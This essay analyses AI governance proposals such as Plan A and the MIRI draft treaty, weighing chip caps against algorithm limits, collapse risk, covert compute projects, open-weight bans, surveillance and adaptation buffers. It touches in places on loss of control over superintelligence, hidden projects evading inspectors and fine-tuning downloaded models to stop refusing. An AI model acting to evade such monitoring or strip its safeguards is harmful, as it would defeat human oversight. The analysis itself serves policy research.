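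Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres but allowed more progress in algorithms. He agrees that this version would leave the world less exposed if the deal collapsed. He still worries that each advance in software would be permanent. If AI systems began to improve themselves, governments would find it harder to stop them and couldn't go back to the earlier methods.

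#### Keeping the choice open

Davidson isn't sure which route is safer, but he argues that governments should start by letting software advance while holding back chips, because this preserves more options. In a few years, they will know more about whether they can detect violations and find covert projects. If software proves more dangerous, they can resume building data centres, though that would take a while. If they start with hardware instead and lose confidence in the threat of destruction, they will have to demolish extremely valuable data centres and factories in peacetime.

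Kokotajlo's point about algorithms also counts against this argument, because people would still know the new software after governments switched to hardware. But Davidson's argument seems stronger early in the deal. Half of Plan A's growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude, comes in the first three years, so governments that chose hardware would have little time to learn before the stock of compute was 100 times as large. A few years of slow software progress would close off fewer options, provided the governments could keep it slow.

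### Restricting chips for decades

Some participants in the LessWrong discussion would rely even more heavily on chip limits. One proposes a variant called Plan A*, which would severely restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve as fast as the remaining chips allowed. The commenter thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. Another participant considers it one of about five plans competitive with the published one.

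Whether such long delays are plausible depends on how much software progress depends on new chips. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, with *β* set to 1, algorithmic efficiency that had been tripling every year rises only 17-fold in the first 15 years after research compute stops growing, and 34-fold in 30 years. Plan A* would therefore gain 15 to 30 years if superintelligence required 17 to 34 times as much effective compute as developers had when the limit began. If efficiency kept tripling every year without more chips, developers would reach that range in about three years. The model leaves out research done by AI systems, which could bring the time closer to three years than to 30.

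#### Dismantling the chip industry

Another commenter goes further and proposes destroying many existing AI chips, the advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, and breaking up the teams that know how to build them. The commenter estimates that rebuilding all this and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a failed agreement.

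China's experience gives some support to this estimate. As another participant points out, China has been trying since around 2019 to build machines for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which print the finest circuits. A team of former ASML engineers reportedly finished a prototype in 2025, and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. Meeting that goal would mean the effort had taken almost a decade, even with ample state support and people who had already worked on such machines.

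AI Futures Project replies that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that a project with a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might then be the most powerful in the world. It imagines that by 2040 such a project has improved its algorithms 10- to 100-fold and is a few years from automating AI research.

The commenter answers that most of the chips would break after about five years. If a fifth of them failed each year, about a tenth would be left after ten years. A tenfold gain from algorithms would then only offset the loss, but a hundredfold gain would leave the project ten times as strong as at the start. The commenter also puts the chance that spies would find the project at over 70 percent, and thinks that governments that had destroyed their own factories would be willing to bomb it.

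#### Whether governments can slow algorithms at all

The same commenter doubts that officials could hold back software as Plan A requires. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its AI smoother to use and perhaps smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many complaints about other matters. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants to cause a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement. The commenter expects such a system to slow software progress by no more than a factor of two and to favor those most willing to bend the rules.

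If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise have tripled every year, progress at half speed would still multiply it 243-fold in ten years. Under Plan A, this would come on top of a roughly 10,000-fold increase in chips. Governments would then have to restrict companies' use of this compute much more tightly, with the same overworked regulators. The commenter trusts governments to control chips and factories more competently because they are physical objects in known places.

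### The beliefs behind the choice

How likely the deal is to collapse matters most. Let *q* be the probability of collapse. Suppose that if the deal holds, the risk of catastrophe is *h* with growing hardware and *s* with growing software. If it collapses, the risks are *H* and *S*. Growing hardware is the safer choice when

*q < (s − h) / [(s − h) + (H − S)]*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that holding back algorithms while hardware grows carries a 10 percent risk under a stable deal and a 70 percent risk if the deal collapses. Holding back chips while software grows carries a 20 percent risk under a stable deal, because the software route produces less readable systems, and a 40 percent risk after a collapse. Holding back algorithms is then better only if the chance of collapse is below 25 percent, or about 3 percent a year over ten years.

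People who think the default path almost certainly leads to disaster should worry less about the extra chips. If the risks after a collapse were 95 and 90 percent, Plan A would be better up to a 67 percent chance of collapse. Davidson similarly argues that if the default path is 99 percent likely to end in extinction, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. But if the default risk is only 10 percent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

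*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, gives a reason to expect the deal to become more stable over time. AI systems could get better at enforcing it, and reliable lie detectors would make it hard to cheat in secret. AI Futures Project thinks these lie detectors are about two thirds likely in a world that pauses at expert-level AI. But the detectors would arrive after much of the chip growth, and they couldn't stop a president from openly abandoning the deal. The United States has reversed its policy on chip exports within months, so a chance of collapse below 3 percent a year looks optimistic.

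The choice also depends on how strongly compute limits software progress. If the limit is weak, extra chips hardly speed up an intelligence explosion and restricting them hardly delays one, so governments have to concentrate on algorithms. If it is strong, a large stock of chips is dangerous and a freeze gains many years. Kokotajlo points out that anyone who thinks a small covert project could quickly reach superintelligence should be even more afraid of what the large companies could do now.

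Under AI Futures Project's estimated fivefold rule, a covert project with a two-hundredth of the legal projects' compute would take about 40 times as long to go through an intelligence explosion, which supports its view that governments can tolerate a few hidden chips. But the same rule gives Davidson's figure of 600 for a collapse in 2040, so anyone who uses it to dismiss covert projects also has to take the dry tinder seriously.

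## Costs, fairness and the case for adapting instead

Government limits on chips or algorithms also hold back people who have no interest in building superintelligence. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, a university laboratory and a small country's tax office depend on much the same chips and methods as the leading AI companies. Critics say that such limits would delay useful inventions, preserve an unequal distribution of chips and let governments watch what people do with AI. Some expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and would use the time before then to build defences.

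### Forgone benefits

There seems to be no published estimate of what a worldwide cap would cost. Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), could help produce one, because it connects growth in compute to the automation of work and then to economic output. But any estimate would depend mainly on how fast the economy would grow with unrestricted AI, and forecasts of that differ enormously.

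If the economy would grow at a yearly rate *f* without a cap and *s* with one, output after *t* years falls short by

*1 − [(1 + s) / (1 + f)]^t*

The table sets *s* at 3 percent and *t* at four years.

| Yearly growth without a cap | Shortfall in output after four years |
|---|---|
| 4 percent | 4 percent |
| 10 percent | 23 percent |
| 50 percent | 78 percent |
| 100 percent | 93 percent |

Séb Krier, a policy analyst who has criticised Plan A, doesn't expect growth of 50 percent in 2032, but AI Futures Project, which quotes him in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, expects explosive growth. Rodriguez and Cox say the economy would roughly double every year even under Plan A's slowdown. People who expect the most from AI therefore expect delay to cost the most, though they often also think fast progress could end in catastrophe. If Krier is right about growth, a cap would cost much less,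 but there would probably be less reason to have one.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to Plan A, argues in *Introducing Plan A* that the slow path would still be very fast by ordinary standards. He imagines cancer cures by 2035 and triple-digit growth, and admits that if AI is only going to produce a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". His argument relies on Plan A letting the world's compute grow roughly 10,000-fold by 2040, so supporters of a freeze on chips can't promise the same progress.

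Alexander also thinks that further delay would at some point do more harm than good, and he puts that point decades rather than centuries away. Each year of preparation reduces the danger from AI, but the world stays exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that AI might help to prevent.

#### What exemptions would save

The table overstates the loss, because under most proposals people could keep using the AI they already have. Suppose governments froze the world's stock of AI chips at the 12 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025. If all of them ran DeepSeek-V3 at a tenth of their peak speed, they could produce about 170,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, or well over 100,000 words. There would still be shortages, because AI agents that write software or do research can use far more than that, but hospitals and schools could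 do a great deal with existing models.

Under the MIRI draft agreement, a hospital could also keep up to 16 H100s on its own premises, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for medical technology. The main loss would be the benefits of better models, such as drugs that existing models can't find. Nobody can list those benefits in advance, so they are easy to leave out of the argument.

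Plan A's exemptions are broader. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of its supplements, describes inference data centres that would accept any request and serve medicine, law, architecture and most other businesses. Members of the public could also buy compute in the research data centres and run experiments on models still in training, a kind of access that university researchers don't have today.

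#### Who would profit from scarcity

A production quota would raise chip prices even for uses that the law exempts. Krier says Plan A would create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because the government restricts supply. AI Futures Project calls this criticism misleading and says it prefers to use markets where it can, including several cap-and-trade schemes in which companies buy and sell permits.

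Who gets these profits depends on how governments hand out the permits. If the quota were 13 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly the 2025 level, and scarcity added $10,000 to the price of each (an invented figure), buyers would pay an extra $130 billion a year. If governments gave the permits to existing chipmakers, Nvidia would receive most of that money. If they auctioned the permits instead, they could spend the money on compute for hospitals, universities and poorer countries.

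### The distribution of chips among countries

The United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. These totals are far below Epoch AI's estimate of the world stock, so they must leave out most chips, but the US and Chinese shares are similar to the Council's. Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* cites an Oxford Internet Institute finding that only 34 countries host any public AI compute and 24 have enough for training.

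Many governments are trying to change this. Deloitte expects companies outside the United States and China to double their share of the world's AI compute by 2030, from 10 percent to about 20. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* urges middle-sized countries to combine their efforts, since none of them can catch up alone. A freeze on chip production would stop most of these efforts before they had much effect. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) argues that the inequality that matters is now in who can produce AI, rather than who can use it. Exemptions for inference would not reduce inequality in production.

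Some supporters of chip controls, including Anthropic, want the American lead over China to grow. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have sorted the world into three tiers, with China and other countries under American arms embargoes at the bottom.

#### What Plan A would change

Plan A would spread compute much more widely. Tom Davidson gives the division before the deal and the projected division for 2040 in a footnote to his critique for Forethought. The last column of the table shows how much each group's compute would grow if the world total rose 10,000-fold.

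| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | About 4,400-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| All other countries | 12% | 45% | 37,500-fold |

No country has to give up chips in this projection, because every country's stock grows. If governments froze the stock instead, the United States would have to give up 56 percent of its chips to bring its share down to 35 percent, and an American government seems very unlikely to agree to that.

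A production quota falls between the two. Suppose factories each year made chips equal to 65 percent of the stock that existed when the quota began. Production in 2025 was 65 percent of the stock at the end of that year. If the United States took a fifth of the new chips, its share of the stock would fall from 80 to 35 percent in about four and a half years. A quota could therefore change today's distribution, but the United States has been getting 72 percent of new AI compute and would have to agree to much less.

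Owning chips also does not guarantee a country a vote. In *Introducing Plan A*, other countries join as observers with little say, and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical forum post, criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In the scenario, a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" decides whether a training practice is unsafe. The post expresses doubt that China would accept any rule that let democracies outvote it.

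Davidson objects to the new distribution for the opposite reason. American compute would fall from ten times China's to less than twice, and China would catch up in algorithms through published research. If the deal then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win a race than it is now. Destroying the new data centres would restore the ten-to-one ratio, but China would keep the algorithms and probably the chip technology. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would end in a single global dictator, though he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. A freeze on chips would avoid his objection by keeping other countries as far behind as they are today.

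### The ban on new open-weight models

From 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, but officials wouldn't search for copies of old ones. AI Futures Project argues that criminals could misuse a downloaded model too easily, because training it to stop refusing requests takes far less compute than building a new model from published code. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten AI companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

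On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but suspects it might take away little in practice. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train. If a 2030 model costs $10 billion, few companies will want to give it away. He worries more that a government would adopt the ban but drop the duty to publish research, which would leave power more concentrated than before. The government could also press foreign companies to block its citizens from using their AI.

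A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own servers can run a downloaded model there but can't afford to train one, so published research is no substitute for open weights. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* compares open weights to encryption, which helps even people who don't use it, because they can switch to it if they need to and using it doesn't in itself attract suspicion. *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta among the companies that signed the 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models. It also gives the supporters' argument that bad people will get such models regardless and good people need them for defence.

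In the same discussion, AI Futures Project says that Plan A would still work without the ban. When someone objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, AI Futures Project replied that they probably would eventually, but that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. If that is right, the ban mainly gains time to build those defences. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release as an alternative to treating openness as all or nothing.

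### Surveillance

Under Plan A, nearly all AI would run in data centres where governments could monitor the traffic. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that this would let governments read almost everything, since the plan predicts that the whole economy will depend on AI. Businesses would ask AI for advice, engineers would design products with it, and politicians would plan campaigns with it. The post compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

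Plan A includes some privacy through zero data retention, which means a company doesn't store users' questions or the answers. But according to the post, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run consumer AI with a full guarantee of this. Another 100 million could run with a partial, "probabilistic" guarantee, and 100 billion with none. By the calculation used above for existing models, 100,000 H100s running DeepSeek-V3 could give each person about 1,000 words a day. The fully private systems would also have to be weaker than the best available. The post adds that the privacy rules would have nothing comparable to the elaborate threats that would hold the United States and China to the rest of the deal.

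#### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander replies that Plan A's chip rules resemble the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and admit inspectors, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can see. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and few people would say these rules have created a surveillance state. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce, because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them.

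The medicine rules do have costs, as Alexander, a psychiatrist, knows from experience. Doctors fill in more forms and argue with pharmacists, and patients miss prescriptions or face severe shortages. For Plan A he concedes three costs:

- The chip industry would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation to about the 95th.
- Governments might have to tax consumer hardware for a while in the 2030s, until manufacturers could redesign it so that it couldn't train AI.
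- Companies would stop training new open-weight models.

He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of computation falls about 30 percent a year anyway. His estimate covers paperwork and inspections, but not the much larger increase that a tight production quota could cause.

The comparison with medicines is convincing for a register of chips or a quota on chips leaving the factory. It is much weaker for reading network traffic, because drug inspectors count pills without listening to what patients tell their doctors.

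AI Futures Project answers that worry differently. It says the American government can already see inside American data centres if it wants to, and that network taps would let the public and foreign governments see inside too. A commenter points out that officials currently have to make a company hand over its records, and need grounds for suspecting wrongdoing. With direct access to the hardware, they could skip that step. This seems a real loss of protection, even if companies already watch their users. Alexander mentions that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada.

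But the limits on private use may not be essential. AI Futures Project says Plan A would still work if a much larger share of AI ran without data retention. A policy that only limits how many chips factories make doesn't require anyone to monitor how the chips are used.

### Adaptation buffers

Monitoring becomes more intrusive if inspectors have to look for ever smaller clusters. This is central to Helen Toner's case against long-term restrictions. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two kinds of policy target in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target covers the most capable systems at any time, which always need a lot of compute. A fixed-capability target is a single ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, that a policy tries to keep away from criminals. That ability keeps getting cheaper after the first developer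 reaches it.

She asks readers to imagine that bomb designs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that once a model can run on local hardware, nobody outside can detect misuse or enforce safeguards.

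Toner would use the period between when experts can see a dangerous capability coming and when it is widely available, which she calls the adaptation buffer. During this period, governments could teach power companies and hospitals about coming attacks, put the newest AI into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for such work as a complement to limits on what AI can do. It uses the term "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt.

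In the summer of 2026, the American government briefly banned Anthropic's Claude Fable, and Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public, both over fears of misuse. Alexander expected open-weight models to match the two within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models were only months behind the frontier, even in hacking, so defenders had only months to prepare.

#### Resilience instead of restriction

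Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists known for describing AI as a "normal technology". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A worldwide cap on chips would do at least the first two.

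Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspection agency and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think the effort worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium. They say AI has no such bottleneck. That is true of capabilities already released, but not of the frontier, where a few factories make nearly all the chips. They also warn that a country relying on restrictions could lose its protection overnight if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. The damage would be worse if the country had neglected its defences.

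Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. Automated tools that find software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone can download them, and defenders have benefited most because they know their own systems best. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus defenses on the later steps of an attack, such as getting materials and equipment. They admit the transition can be rough. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major websites. Many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

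They also explain why governments have done so little. Resilience requires legislators, many agencies and thousands of local bodies to work together, while a president can restrict a few companies alone. This weakens their case somewhat, because if governments are slow at ordinary policy, a buffer of a few months won't be enough and a longer one would be worth a lot.

#### Where a cap conflicts with adaptation

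Toner argues against a cap meant to keep one dangerous ability out of reach forever. Such a cap would also take tools away from defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI to search for flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and small businesses, which requires chips, and small security teams may depend on open-weight models. A government that has just negotiated a cap may also feel less need to pay for vaccines and software repairs.

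Toner doesn't reject all limits, though. She says better forecasts of coming capabilities and limited measures that delay their spread can both lengthen a buffer. She also thinks export controls can reduce the number of developers at the frontier, even though they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

#### How much time a cap could add

Suppose the first developer needs *K* times as much training compute as a small group can afford. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year through better algorithms, and each dollar buys *h* times as much computation, a group with a fixed budget catches up after

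*log(K) / log(r × h)* years

The table sets *K* at 500, roughly the ratio between Grok 4's training compute and a run of 10^24 FLOP.

| Policy | *r* | *h* | Years until the small group catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Chips stop improving | 3 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Algorithms improve more slowly | 1.5 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1 | 15.3 |

For this purpose, slowing algorithms helps much more than freezing chip performance. A shortage that raised chip prices would push *h* below 1 and add more time. But the calculation applies only to groups that train their own models. Someone who can download an equally good open-weight model doesn't need to wait, so the buffer often ends when a company releases one.

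A cap could still help by slowing the companies that make open-weight models. If it cut everyone's yearly growth in effective compute from 9-fold to 2.25-fold, a three-month lag behind the leading models would grow to about eight months. But the lag would stay short if it mostly reflects the time needed to copy a leading model.

Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than humans, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against such machines. She also doubts it would work if progress is so fast that several threats arrive within a few years. The MIRI draft is mainly about losing control of superintelligence, so better vaccines and safer software wouldn't remove the reason for its cap.

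One advantage of defences over any agreement is that they keep working if it fails. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's own estimate is a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or more than 6 percent a year. If that happened, hospitals that had repaired their software in the meantime would still be harder to attack.
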